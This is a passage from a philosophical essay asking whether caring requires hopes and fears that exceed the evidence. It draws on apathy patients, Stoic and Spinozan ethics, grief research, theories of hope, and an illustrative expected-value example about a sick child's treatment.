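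Michel Habib, in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning and enjoy gardening and fine cooking. After several small strokes he did things "just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm", and ate only on principle. He saw his neurologist for seven years and never began the conversation. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about during the long silences, he always answered that he had been thinking of nothing. Another of Habib's patients, a retired police officer, showed no concern for his relatives or himself, and didn't ask for food even after a day without it. Habib does not think these patients are depressed, because depressed people feel sad and brood, and his patients did neither.

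The people in Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* have the same syndrome. Mr. M stopped swimming in his own pool, sank to the bottom, and realised without alarm that he was drowning. He pushed himself to the surface only when he saw his daughter diving in to save him. A 70-year-old teacher called her nephew's death "quite tragic" and said it would once have devastated her but was now no great matter. She still judges the death correctly, so if she no longer cares about her nephew, as her remark suggests, her case is further evidence that people can judge something to be important without caring about it.

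These patients can have impaired reasoning as well as diminished emotion. The professor had an excellent memory, but he did very badly on a card-sorting test that requires discovering a rule by trial and error. Still, reasoning and concern can recover separately. Habib cites a travelling salesman who became indifferent to his family and his business after two small strokes. His memory and abstract reasoning came back within a year, but his indifference stayed. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes the opposite pattern in LD, a young kitchen worker who had a cardiac arrest. Between the second and third year, his scores for emotional indifference and lack of drive improved by about 75 per cent, but he still did poorly on tests of memory and mental flexibility. If reasoning well suppressed concern, we might expect one to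 recover at the expense of the other, but this didn't happen in either man.

These patients may also have kept more feeling than they show. *Disconnecting force from money* reports an experiment in which 13 people with auto-activation deficit and 13 with Parkinson's disease squeezed a hand grip. The two groups did equally well when told how hard to squeeze. When a harder squeeze could win them money, both groups also had similar skin responses to the sums on offer, but those with auto-activation deficit squeezed no harder for a large sum than for a small one. The money seems to have registered with them without moving them to act. The comparison is imperfect, because people with Parkinson's disease are often apathetic too. But Habib also allows that people with auto-activation deficit may still feel emotions they no longer express.

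Auto-activation deficit is therefore better evidence that caring needs motivation than that it needs hope and fear. Frankfurt could accept this without giving up his view that caring is a matter of the will.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "liking", the pleasure a thing gives, from "wanting", the pull that makes it grab an animal's attention and makes the animal work to get it. *On the physiology of jouissance* explains that researchers measure liking in rats by the rats' facial reactions to a taste, and wanting by how much effort the rats will make for a reward. Interfering with the chemical messenger dopamine did not change how much the rats seemed to like sugar. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Robinson, who conclude that wanting depends on large and robust brain systems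 that include dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, fragile ones that do not need dopamine.

Wanting something and enjoying it usually go together, but *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* gives addiction as the clearest exception. Addicts may crave a drug long after they have stopped enjoying it, even while recognising the harm it does. Some researchers doubt that wanting and enjoying are so separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out a rival theory by Edmund Rolls, in which the reward an animal works for is also the source of its emotion when it gets or misses that reward.

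Neither "wanting" nor liking is caring. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* points out that "wanting," in the sense marked by the quotation marks, need not have a conscious goal. An addict who craves a drug is not concerned for the drug's sake. A parent who gives her child medicine at three in the morning probably doesn't enjoy it, but she wants her child to recover and can say so. Berridge and Robinson treat desires of this kind as wanting in the ordinary sense. The professor could still form such aims, since he ate on principle and sometimes taught his classes, but he no longer felt any pull toward them.

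*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man in whom a drug restored some of that pull. After strokes in his basal ganglia, his IQ was normal but he had no interest in other people. He lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. In one test, the faster he moved his eyes to a target when a traffic light turned green, the more money he won. The largest rewards went to people who began the movement before the light changed, at the risk of a small fine for moving too soon. Healthy volunteers made early movements in 42 per cent of trials and KD in 8 per cent. On ropinirole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors, he made them in 45 per cent, and his winnings rose from 14 pence a trial to 27, as much as the best volunteers won.

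KD also talked more freely, took more interest in what went on around him, and found work. He is only one patient, and practice may have helped him. But practice does not easily explain why his winnings had fallen back to about 14 pence during a four-week break after he took an earlier dopamine drug. His interest in life and his success at the task improved together, and nothing in the report suggests that either improvement required him to overrate his chances.

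### Feeling and unfounded feeling

Even if stronger evidence showed that no human being without emotions can care about anything, it would not follow that caring requires irrational hopes and fears. A fully rational agent would have to lack only the hopes and fears that are unfounded or misdirected. To show that such an agent cannot care, we would need to find people who lost their unfounded hopes and fears, kept the well-founded ones, and stopped caring as a result. But as far as anyone can tell, Elliot and the teacher lost reactions that would have been appropriate, such as unease about a risky business venture or grief for a nephew. Both patients also have human brains, so their cases cannot show whether an agent built differently would need emotions to care.

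Damasio's account of the gambling task fits badly with step 2. A healthy player who sweats as she reaches for deck A is responding correctly, because A is a losing deck. She has seen its losses, and they are evidence for her fear even if she can't yet say what is wrong with the deck. Learned fears do sometimes misfire, as when someone who was once burned flinches from a cold stove, but she would be just as safe from burns if she flinched only from hot ones.

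One patient comes closer to what step 2 needs, because he seems more rational than other people in one respect and also less sympathetic. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, tested MJ, a 59-year-old man with ventromedial damage on both sides of his brain, along with 16 patients with frontal damage on one side and 33 healthy volunteers. On each trial, participants chose one of two coloured squares and then bet on their choice. Each square had either a 30 or a 70 per cent chance of winning, and these chances switched from time to time. A rational player bets according to how likely the chosen square is to win. Healthy people's bets also depended on how much they had bet the time before and how good the other square seemed.

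MJ's previous bets influenced him less. He did not pick winning squares significantly more often than the volunteers, but he bet high at the right moments. He won £114, more than anyone else, while the volunteers won about £14 on average. The patients with damage on one side also showed weaker biases, though they won no more than the volunteers. MJ's doctors describe him as having reduced empathy, so a defender of step 2 might say that he became more rational and cared less.

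But MJ is not fully rational. He can take more than half an hour to choose from a menu. He also has outbursts of temper over very little that last up to an hour, so he still has emotions that do not fit their objects. The bias he mostly lacks is a tendency to let one bet affect the next, which isn't a hope or fear for anyone. His case would support step 2 only if losing that tendency had reduced his empathy, and the experiment gives no reason to think it did.

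## Stoics and Spinoza on caring without hope or fear

The neurological patients lost feelings through injury. The Stoics, a school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, thought that people could rid themselves of hope and fear by reasoning well, and would be better for it. Their ideal was the sage, a perfectly wise person who they thought was very rare, if he had ever existed. He is the oldest detailed model of a fully rational agent. Diogenes Laertius, in *The Lives of the Philosophers*, reports that the sage never agrees to anything false, marries, and has children. If he also cares about those children, then step 1 is wrong that hope and fear are part of caring.

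### Passions as false judgements

The Stoics held that only virtue is good, only vice is bad, and everything else is *indifferent*, including life, health and wealth. Diogenes Laertius gives one of their arguments. Good things always benefit people and never harm them, just as heat always warms and never chills. But people can use health and wealth well or badly, so neither is good. The Stoic Posidonius disagreed and counted health and wealth as goods.

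The Stoics called a thing "indifferent" if a person can be happy without it, though he may still have a reason to choose it. Nobody has a reason to want an even number of hairs on his head, but health is a *preferred* indifferent. It has value because it helps people live in accordance with nature, and a sensible person chooses it over illness when he can.

A passion, on this theory, treats an indifferent thing as good or bad. Chrysippus, the third head of the school, held that passions simply are judgements of this kind. The sage makes no such mistakes, but he still has three "good feelings", which concern what is really good or bad:

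| | Passion | The sage's good feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Something good is present | pleasure | joy |
| Something good is to come | desire | wish |
| Something bad is present | grief | none |
| Something bad is to come | fear | caution |

Hope is not on Diogenes Laertius's list, but it would belong with desire. Grief has no rational counterpart because the only bad thing is vice, and the sage has none. So if his child dies, he has no feeling that fits the event.

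The parent whose child has a one in twenty chance of recovery is afraid because she judges that something terrible will probably happen. A Stoic would accept her estimate of the odds but say she is wrong to think the child's death terrible. His objection therefore differs from step 2, which is about evidence.

### How to stop hoping

In the fifth letter of *Seneca's Epistles Volume I* (1917 translation), the Roman Stoic Seneca passes on advice from an earlier Stoic, Hecato, that whoever stops hoping will also stop fearing. Seneca compares hope and fear to a prisoner and his guard, bound by the same chain, and says both belong to a mind in suspense about the future. He adds that animals run from the dangers they see and then forget them, while people torment themselves about the past and the future.

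Hoping for something involves both wanting it and being unsure of it. The parent can't make herself sure of the outcome, so to stop hoping she would have to change how she wants it. In the *Handbook*, the Stoic teacher Epictetus tells beginners to give up desire for the time being and to pursue things only lightly and "with exceptions". Scholars call this acting with reservation. A parent who acts with reservation sets out to get her child well *if nothing prevents it*. She can arrange the treatment and sit up every night, and if the child dies, she has not failed to get anything she wanted unconditionally.

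*The Handbook* also advises people to remind themselves what kind of thing they love, starting with something small, such as an earthenware jug. When they kiss their child, they should say that they are kissing a human being, so that they will not be disturbed if the child dies. This involves no self-deception, because children are mortal. But a parent can keep this in mind and still think that her child's death would be a disaster. To be calm about it, she also has to accept the Stoic view that death is not bad.

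Seneca did not expect this of everyone. In *On Groundless Fears*, he tells people who cannot face their fears resolutely to counter one weakness with another, tempering fear with hope and believing what they prefer when the matter is in doubt. This is close to what the parent does when she tells everyone that her child will get well. But Seneca recommends it to people who are not yet wise as a remedy for fear, and he doesn't suggest that they need it in order to care. He gives the opposite advice in *On Despising Death*, where he tells his friend Lucilius, who is worried about a lawsuit, to assume that he will certainly lose and then consider how bad that would be. If Lucilius actually believed that he would certainly lose, his belief would also go beyond the evidence.

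### Spinoza on doubt

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza agreed that people who live by reason depend less on hope and fear, but he did not think these emotions rest on a mistake about what is good. In his *Ethics* (1677), he defines joy as an increase in a person's power to act and sadness as a decrease. Hope is an unsteady joy that comes from thinking of something whose outcome we doubt, and fear is an unsteady sadness with the same source. The two always occur together. A parent who hopes for her child's recovery also imagines what could prevent it, and this saddens her.

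In proposition 47 of Part IV of the Ethics, Spinoza argues that hope and fear cannot be good in themselves. Fear is a kind of sadness, which he considers bad in itself because it weakens us, and nobody hopes without also fearing. Hope and fear can be good only indirectly, when they restrain an excessive pleasure. He adds that both show defective knowledge and a lack of power in the mind.

The defect Spinoza describes is ignorance rather than bad reasoning, so this does not support step 2. His definitions of hope and fear require only that a person doubt the outcome, and she ought to doubt it when the chance is one in twenty. He also thinks people can have only very inadequate knowledge of how long anything will last. A parent may therefore draw the right conclusions from the doctors' figures and still feel both hope and fear.

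Spinoza expects more of a rational person than accurate credences. He thinks that understanding something by reason means seeing that it had to happen, and that people who understood the future this way would feel the same about it as about the present. He also says that anyone who does good out of fear, to escape something bad, is not led by reason. His example contrasts a sick man, who eats food he dislikes because he is afraid to die, with a healthy man, who enjoys his meal. On this view, a rational parent may feel fear, but she gives the medicine because she wants her child to be well.

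Spinoza holds that reason can lead us to do anything that a passion leads us to do. He therefore considers pity useless in a person who lives by reason, since that person would help anyway. But he calls a person inhuman if neither reason nor pity moves them to help others. He also admits that few people live by reason, and that for the rest, hope and fear do more good than harm.

Love is harder to separate from fear than helpfulness is. Spinoza defines love as joy together with the idea of its external cause, which leaves out hope and fear. But he also holds that we are saddened when we imagine the destruction of something we love, and a parent who doesn't know whether her child will live can hardly avoid imagining the child's death. This supports the corrected step 1, that caring includes a disposition to hope and fear, but it gives no reason to think that those hopes and fears must exceed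 the evidence.

### Whether the sage loves his child

In *The Discourses of Epictetus, with the Encheridion and Fragments*, Epictetus says that an ordinary person laments over what happens to his child, his brother or his father. A philosopher, if he ever had to lament, would lament only over himself, because nothing outside his will can harm his will. But caring, as Frankfurt and others describe it, exposes a person to loss through what happens to someone else, and a father who would lose nothing if his child died does not seem to love the child.

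Martha Nussbaum develops a theory of emotion from this disagreement in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001). She agrees with Chrysippus that emotions are judgements of value. In her view, her grief for her mother was a recognition that someone very important in her own life was gone for good. Such emotions concern people and things that matter to our flourishing and that we do not fully control. The Stoics thought nothing fit that description, so all these judgements were false, but Nussbaum thinks many of them are true. When the parent fears for her child, she rightly acknowledges that her own life can go badly because of something she cannot prevent. The sage may treat his child kindly, but he cannot make this judgement.

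Epictetus did not think he was asking anyone to love less, and Sadler, in *Explaining Epictetus on Love and Friendships*, denies that he wanted people to withdraw from their families. In *The Works of Epictetus*, a visitor confesses that when his daughter was dangerously ill, he could not bear to stay with her and ran away until he heard she had recovered. The visitor thinks this was natural for a father. Epictetus gets him to agree that affection and reason are both natural and right, and so cannot conflict. He then asks whether the girl's mother, nurse and tutor, who also loved her, should have left too. If they had, she would have been alone or would have died among people who did not love her. The visitor admits that he would not want his own family to show him such affection if he were ill. Epictetus concludes that running away was not affectionate.

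The story shows that fear can stop people from doing what caring requires, but it is less clear that people can care without fear. The father may have loved his daughter and still behaved badly, and the mother who stayed may have been just as frightened. Epictetus would need an example of a parent who stays calmly because she believes her child's death would not be bad, and he would need to show that she loves the child as much as a frightened parent does.

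The Stoics had some basis for saying that the sage cares about others. Diogenes Laertius reports that they considered parental affection natural and thought that bad men lack it. They also distinguished the sage's calm from that of people who are calm only because they are hard and nothing makes an impression on them. They listed affection and goodwill as kinds of wish, one of the sage's good feelings, and an ancient collection of Stoic definitions explains goodwill as wishing someone good things for that person's own sake.

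But Stoics hold that the only good things are virtue and what depends on it. The sage can wish for his daughter to become wise and just. He will also try to cure her illness, but he does so because health is preferred, not because the illness is bad for her, which his theory denies. The Stoics compared the sage to an archer who does everything he can to hit the target, although his real goal is to shoot well. The sage is in this way like the dutiful nurse, who may care only about doing her job properly.

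The sage may be open to loss in one respect. According to Diogenes Laertius, the Stoics counted a friend's happiness as an external good and a friend's unhappiness as an external evil, and also counted happiness in one's children as a good. Since happiness depends on virtue, the sage would then lose something if his daughter grew up cruel, though still nothing if she died. Even this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory, in which the sage has no feeling in response to a present evil.

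### Grief and recovery

Losing something is different from suffering over the loss, and ordinary people suffer less over their losses than they expect to. Moller (2007), in *Love and Death*, collects research on people whose spouses had died. In one study, nearly half of the bereaved did not develop even mild depression. In another, the bereaved were significantly more depressed than a comparison group only at two months after the death. About 10 per cent became markedly happier than before. Some people never recover, and the risk of dying rises sharply soon after a spouse's death. But Moller concludes that most bereaved spouses do not suffer significant long-term distress, and says the same pattern holds for many other losses, including the loss of a child.

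Moller rejects the cynical inference that most people never cared much about their husbands and wives. That view appeals to Frankfurt's remark that people who care about something make themselves vulnerable to losses. Moller replies that there is too much evidence of caring from before the death, since people make sacrifices for their spouses and are pained by their spouses' smallest misfortunes. He also imagines a "Super-resilient" species whose members would walk through fire for their spouses, but who shrug when a spouse dies and check what is on television. He grants that they care deeply until then. If he is right, a person can care about someone without being disposed to grieve for them.

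The sage must go further than the Super-resilient. He is as calm during his spouse's illness as after the death, and he denies that the death was bad. The Super-resilient show "tremendous concern" while their spouses are alive, and nothing suggests that they are free of fear. They could also agree that they have lost something valuable, even though they no longer feel the loss.

Moller thinks that even ordinary resilience gives us something to regret. It may show that we matter less to the people we love than we supposed, just as a baseball player was not very important if his team does equally well without him. He also suggests that emotions work somewhat like sense organs and that we perceive value partly through them, so a widower who knows his wife is dead but has stopped feeling the loss may no longer see how good his marriage was. On this view, grief is more accurate than calm, and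 a rational person could have reason to wish she grieved longer. This is a problem for the Stoics, but it does not support step 2 either, because the person who feels more also perceives value more accurately.

Moller also describes academics who are denied tenure and soon recover, helped by elaborate theories about conspiracies and departmental politics. This self-deception *ends* their distress, much as Allison's self-deception about her daughter quelled her fear. Moller doubts that the bereaved recover in this way.

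Smuts argues in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience* that resilience is troubling mainly because we will stop caring about the people we loved, and less because we will be blind to their past importance. In *Regret, Resilience, and the Nature of Grief* (2018), Michael Cholbi accepts much of Moller's conclusion but thinks grief is a process of paying attention to a loss, not a single state in which we perceive it.

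People can also recover without forgetting what they have lost. In the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*, a friend finds the philosopher Zhuangzi drumming on a tub and singing soon after his wife's death. Zhuangzi says he grieved at first, until he reflected that her life and death had followed one another like the seasons. Nussbaum explains fading grief in a similar way. In her account, a death destroys hopes and plans that involved the dead person, and the pain lessens as mourners build new ones, though they may still believe that the person was enormously important to them.

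Both of these mourners grieved before they recovered. *The Handbook* tells parents to prepare for a child's death so that it will not disturb them at all, for the sake of their own peace of mind. Psyche's *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?* points out that mourners who think about their own resilience have shifted their attention from the dead person to themselves. A parent who followed *The Handbook* might be making the same shift while her child was still alive.

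### Compassion with equanimity

Buddhist ethics also combines concern with calm, but it does not ask people to believe that suffering is harmless. It recommends four attitudes towards all living beings: loving-kindness, compassion, joy at their happiness, and equanimity. The fifth-century commentator Buddhaghosa warns that each has a "near enemy", a state that people easily mistake for it. The near enemy of compassion is sorrow, and that of equanimity is the indifference of someone who hasn't understood what is happening.

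Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, argues in the *Bodhicaryāvatāra* that we should prevent suffering because it is suffering, no matter whose it is. He also sees no point in being unhappy about a misfortune, because we have no need to be if we can remedy it, and unhappiness doesn't help if we can't. An objector in the poem complains that compassion brings much suffering. Śāntideva replies that compassion is worth accepting if it removes more suffering than it causes. He adds that people who have trained their minds will plunge into the worst hell to help others, as gladly as geese plunge into a lotus pond.

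Someone like this seems to care about a sick child more than the Stoic sage does, because he thinks the child's pain is bad and acts for that reason. But he may not love the child as a parent does. Śāntideva wants compassion to extend equally to everyone, and he warns against attachment to particular people, who will soon die. A parent accepts no substitute for her own child, and it's hard to see how she could still feel that way if she gave up every attachment. Śāntideva's ideal makes general concern without hope or fear easier to believe in than parental love without them.

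### If the sage cares, and if he does not

If the Stoic sage cares about his child, step 1 is false. Even the corrected version fails, because the sage isn't disposed to hope or fear, however uncertain the outcome. Frankfurt could agree that caring requires no particular feelings, but he could not accept the sage as the Stoics describe him, because the child's death would be no loss to the sage.

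If the sage does not care, step 1 survives, and Stoicism offers an argument for the necessity claim that does not rely on odds or self-deception. Caring about a child involves being disposed to fear her death. This fear includes the judgement that her death would be bad, which the Stoics consider false. So nobody whose judgements are all true can care about a child. The argument is valid, but it can persuade only someone who believes that a child's death is not bad, and few people drawn to the necessity claim believe that. If Nussbaum is right that such a death is a real loss, the frightened parent has judged it correctly and the sage is mistaken.

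## Whether strong hope and fear must exceed the evidence

Step 2 is the claim that the hopes and fears in caring exceed the evidence about how likely an outcome is. A parent can be wrong about how likely her child's death is even if she is right that it would be terrible. Whether Step 2 is true depends on how confident people must be that something will happen to hope for it or fear it as strongly as they do when someone they love is in danger.

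The usual definition of hope, which philosophers call the standard account, requires hardly any confidence that the hoped-for outcome will happen. The philosopher J. P. Day required only some degree of probability, however small, so a parent could hope for her child's recovery even if she thought its probability was only 0.0001. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly every account of hope allows people to hope for outcomes that improbable.

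Some philosophers set a stricter standard for rational hope. Moellendorf, in *Hope and Reasons*, permits a hope only if there are adequate reasons for it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists him among those who think the outcome must also be probable to some degree. If one chance in twenty were too low, the parent's hope would be irrational even though her credence was exactly right. But she would not be deceiving herself, and it is hard to see why one in twenty would be too low when the alternative is losing the child.

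### Equal odds and unequal hopes

A well-known weakness of the standard account is that two people can want the same thing equally and agree about the odds, yet only one of them hopes. Ariel Meirav's example, which *Hope and Agency* retells, comes from the prison film *The Shawshank Redemption*. Andy and Red both want to be free, and both put the chance at one in a thousand. Andy, who hopes, stresses that freedom is *possible*, while Red, who doesn't, stresses that the chance is *only* one in a thousand.

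Adrienne Martin's example is closer to the case of the sick child. Stonestreet, in a review of Martin's *How We Hope*, describes Alan and Bess, who have advanced cancer and have run out of standard treatments. Both badly want to be cured, and both join an early trial of a drug they know has about a 1 per cent chance of helping them. Alan says he joined to help future patients, while Bess says she joined for that slim chance. *Hope and Agency* adds a third patient, Chris, who wants to live, hears the same figure, and despairs. All three meet the standard definition of hope.

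A defender of step 2 could say that Bess hopes more because she secretly thinks the drug is more likely to work. Martin stipulates that she doesn't, but perhaps no real patient is like Bess. This matters in practice for cancer researchers. *Troubling Hope* reports that some ethicists would turn away patients who hope to benefit from early trials, because they think such hope shows that the patients cannot give valid consent. The article argues that hoping to benefit is not a good enough reason to reject someone.

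The prisoners may not be a perfect example either. Bovens points out that Andy comes from a background in which people could overcome setbacks, while Red's gave him few opportunities. The two men might then have different credences, each supported by his own experience, and neither would be irrational. This explanation doesn't apply to Alan and Bess, who have the same information about the same drug. If they agree about the odds, Bess's hope must contain something besides a desire and a credence.

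### What strong hope might add

Bovens answers by pointing to the mental imagery in his definition. Huber (2024), in *Imaginative Hope*, recounts Bovens's example of Sophie, who arrives late at a party and asks the host whether he had hoped she would come. He had believed she might, and he is glad to see her, but if he had not thought about it, he had not hoped for it. The parent, by contrast, keeps picturing her child walking out of the hospital.

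Bovens warns that hoping makes wishful thinking harder to resist, just as it is harder to stop eating peanuts when they are within reach. The vivid images involved in hoping can make it harder to tell fantasy from reality. Hoping also sometimes does improve the odds. Someone who hopes to jump across a creek may jump better for it, and people wrongly infer that hoping can also improve the weather for a picnic. Bovens still thinks a person can hope and stay sober about the evidence.

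He also distinguishes hoping from being *hopeful*. Someone with a seriously ill relative may at first assume that the relative will recover. As the test results get worse, this person may say that they are still hoping but are no longer hopeful. The parent who tells everyone that her child will get well is hopeful in this sense. If she stopped assuming it, she would still hope, and she would certainly still care.

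Imagery does not explain Chris's case, since he could picture his recovery in detail and still despair because he expects never to recover. *Are Hopeful Imaginings Valuable?* also disputes that hope always needs imagery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Andrew Chignell explains the difference between hope and despair by attention instead. A hopeful person tends to focus on the outcome as possible, and a despairing person focuses on it as improbable. This description fits Andy and Red almost exactly. Both are attending to a fact about the same odds, so neither is mistaken about them.

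Meirav's own solution leaves more room for error. Ratcliffe (2023) explains in *The Underlying Unity of Hope and Trust* that, for Meirav, an ill person could give recovery some probability, imagine it, act as though it will happen, and still lack hope. She hopes if she regards whatever the outcome depends on, such as nature, fate or God, as good, and despairs if she does not. A parent may have excellent grounds for regarding her child's doctors as good. But if she thinks that fate is on her child's side, her belief is unsupported, and it would be strange for her to still accept odds of one in twenty. However, people also hope to win lotteries, where the outcome depends on luck, and they hope for justice under governments they consider bad.

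### Acting as if

Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, comes closest to step 2. He calls the desire and belief of the standard account *superficial* hope. In *substantial* hope, people act as if the outcome they want will happen, or at least has a good chance of happening. He models this on precaution. Homeowners who have agreed on a $100,000 price with a builder are often advised to plan as if the work will cost $110,000. They can do so while believing that the builder will keep to his price. The plan protects them against an overrun, and they don't have to revise it whenever material prices change.

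Hope guards against losing heart, much as precaution guards against disaster. Pettit says many people find a 10 per cent chance of success so depressing that they may lower their chances further. If they put their hope in success, they can keep the full 10 per cent chance. Hope also keeps them steady as the evidence changes. A parent who hopes in this way might talk to her child about next summer whether that morning's blood test was good or bad.

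Pettit writes that hoping means placing a confidence in an outcome that may exceed one's belief in it. People show this extra confidence in how they act and respond, and they need not change their minds about the odds, so his claim differs from step 2, though it sounds similar. He denies that they deceive themselves, because they can openly admit what they are doing and why. Hoping involves some make-believe, as does the homeowner's budget.

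One of Pettit's concessions is harder to defend. He allows that a person may refuse to listen to all the evidence because her hope is fragile and might not survive it. Yet he also says that deciding not to look for evidence that may disturb a belief is mild self-deception. If the parent won't hear the results of the latest scan, her credence of 0.05 may soon be out of date. Pettit could reply that she is protecting a way of acting rather than a belief, but this is a fair reply only if she admits that she no longer knows the odds.

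Substantial hope is also a remedy for a human weakness. Pettit says that creatures like Mr Spock, who would not be ruled by their feelings, might do best by following the facts. A fully rational parent might therefore not need such hope. She would keep going because one chance in twenty is worth the effort. It would be strange to say that she cared less than a parent who could keep going only by acting as if the odds were better.

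### A licence to hope

Martin objects that hopeful people think their chances, such as they are, are good enough to try. They don't usually describe themselves as acting as if those chances were better. On her account, which Stonestreet sets out, Bess treats the 1 per cent chance as a licence to count her desire for a cure, and what would be good about being cured, as reasons to make plans, fantasise and feel optimistic. How much a small chance permits depends on a person's other ends, so it might allow one patient to plan for next year and another only to daydream. If challenged, Bess might answer that she knows the chance is remote, but that using it to stay optimistic is the only way she can cope.

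The credence itself has to meet a different standard, and Martin considers it irrational to give an outcome a probability that the evidence does not warrant. She calls Bess's attitude "hoping against hope", which a second review of *How We Hope* quotes her as explaining is hoping for something one values highly "but believes is highly unlikely". A patient who had convinced herself that her odds were good would therefore not be hoping against hope.

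Stonestreet asks what Martin would say if Alan insisted that he couldn't help hoping. Alan would be treating his desire as a reason to make plans while thinking that he shouldn't, which Stonestreet suggests might be weakness of will. Alan could be in this state with a credence of exactly 1 per cent. *Hope and Agency* argues more broadly that Pettit and Martin both treat hope too much as a matter of decision. People in love find themselves hoping whether they want to or not, and willpower can't make anyone more hopeful. If this is right, the parent at the bedside may have little control over how much she hopes, but it doesn't follow that she has the odds wrong.

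Cheshire Calhoun distinguishes the future that people plan for from the future as they experience it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she thinks that hope includes an idea of a definite future in which one succeeds, and that this idea can motivate people independently of their desires. A parent of a sick child might plan for the treatment to fail and still feel, day to day, that she is on the way to her child's next birthday. This feeling could easily become a belief that her child will live to that birthday. But on Calhoun's distinction, she can have the feeling and still base her plans on the doctors' figures.

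These accounts also help answer an argument for believing against the evidence. People who pursue difficult long-term goals usually have plenty of evidence that they may fail. If being serious about a goal requires believing they will succeed, they have to ignore some of that evidence. Rioux replies that they can be serious if they hope to succeed. Jackson (2020) similarly argues that hope, like belief and faith, can make a long-term commitment rational despite contrary evidence.

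### Fitting fear and stubborn fear

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson point out that even a fear of something dangerous can be out of proportion, as when a small danger terrifies someone. They also warn against confusing whether an emotion is fitting with whether it is good in other ways. A surgeon may operate better if she isn't afraid, but that isn't evidence that the operation is safe. *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (2025) likewise distinguishes whether fear is fitting from whether it is useful or a desirable trait.

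The right size for a fear presumably depends on how likely the bad outcome is and how bad it would be. The parent's child has a 95 per cent chance of not recovering, so even extreme fear is in proportion. Caring people can also fear distant dangers too little. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people in the twentieth century *ought* to fear for future generations. The 2025 paper interprets this as a demand that they use their imagination to become more sensitive to what may happen to people not yet born. Someone who did this might come to care more because her fear had grown to match the danger.

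Fears of remote dangers are better evidence for step 2. Many parents of healthy children worry about kidnappers far more than the statistics justify, and Bovens notes that fear can turn into a phobia that has little connection to harm. But some of what looks like exaggerated fear is precaution. A parent may be 98 per cent sure that a rash is harmless and still take her child to the doctor, because missing a serious illness would be much worse than wasting an afternoon. In Pettit's analysis of precaution, it can also be rational to plan for an outcome one thinks unlikely if one is sufficiently averse to it.

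Other fears persist even though the person knows they are unfounded. D'Arms and Jacobson call such emotions *recalcitrant*. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2008) discusses the Skywalk, a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon. Nobody would step onto it if they had the slightest doubt that it would hold, yet people who walk to the middle may still feel vertigo. Gendler says that they *believe* they are safe but *alieve*, roughly, that they are very high up and should get off.

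Parents can be in a similar state. Suppose the treatment works, the doctors say that the illness won't return, and the mother believes them. She may still wake at night and check that the child is breathing. Her fear is irrational because it doesn't fit its object, and it probably comes from caring. But she doesn't sustain it by deceiving herself, since she knows that the child is safe. She also doesn't need the fear in order to care. If the child's father believed the doctors and slept through the night, nobody would conclude that he had stopped loving his child. Perhaps human beings can't be disposed to have well-founded fears without having some stubborn ones too. That would make complete rationality difficult for human parents, but it would not make the stubborn fears part of their love.

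### The arithmetic of the ill child

The parent's credence matters most when she has to decide about treatment. Suppose a cure is worth 100 units to the child, and the pain and sickness from treatment are a burden of 3 units if the treatment is mild and 20 if it is harsh. Nobody can measure these things so precisely, and the units only illustrate the reasoning. Each treatment cures 5 children in 100.

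The expected benefit of either treatment is the chance of a cure multiplied by its value, 0.05 × 100 = 5. The mild treatment is worth trying because its burden is 3, which leaves a net benefit of 2, but the harsh one has a burden of 20 and so isn't worth trying, because 5 − 20 = −15. If 100 children had the harsh treatment, five would gain 100 units each, or 500 in all, but together the children would bear a burden of 2,000.

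Now suppose that the child's father has talked himself into a credence of 0.6. He expects a benefit of 60, so he would accept either treatment. He thinks the harsh one offers a net gain of 40, but it actually offers an expected loss of 15, which his child would bear.

| Parent's credence in a cure | Expected benefit by that credence | Mild treatment (burden 3) | Harsh treatment (burden 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
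| 0.01 | 1 | refuses | refuses |
| 0.05 | 5 | accepts | refuses |
| 0.6 | 60 | accepts | accepts |

A slight exaggeration might do no harm. The harsh treatment seems worthwhile only to someone whose credence is above 0.2, so a parent who believed the chance was 0.15 would make the same two decisions as one who believed it was 0.05. But the more hopeful parent would choose wrongly if the doctors offered a treatment with a burden of 10. Too little hope can also hurt the child. A parent whose credence fell to 0.01 would refuse even the mild treatment, which is worth trying.

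The parent with a credence of 0.05 can still hope as fiercely as the father does. She may be 90 per cent sure of finding a space in the hospital car park and hope for that only mildly. Her hope for the cure is stronger because much more is at stake. Stakes can also change the right decision. If the cure were worth 1,000 units, the harsh treatment's expected benefit would be 50, which would outweigh its burden of 20. But the units measure what the cure is worth to the child, so the father can't justify the treatment by how desperately he wants it to work.

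Bovens thinks that hope and fear can help people make such choices. He discusses a coin-toss bet that the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague. Heads would win the colleague $200, and tails would lose him $100. The bet gains $50 on average, but the colleague would accept it only if he could play a hundred times. Bovens says that people turn down good gambles because they fixate on the possible loss, and that hope corrects this by drawing their attention to the possible gain. Fear similarly restrains people who are too eager to take bad gambles. So hope might help the parent agree to the mild treatment, which will probably fail, and fear might help her refuse the harsh one. In both cases, she would be making the best choice given the correct odds.

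Given the same numbers, Pettit's kind of hope would be dangerous when a mother chooses her child's treatment. If she *acts* as if the chance were 0.6 when she signs the consent form, she will choose the harsh treatment, and her private belief that the chance is 0.05 won't help her child. Pettit says that when an outcome is out of people's hands, hope keeps their spirits up and affects what they do in other matters. The mother can hope in this way at the bedside, but she needs the real figure when she talks to the doctors.

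### Wanting what one knows to be impossible

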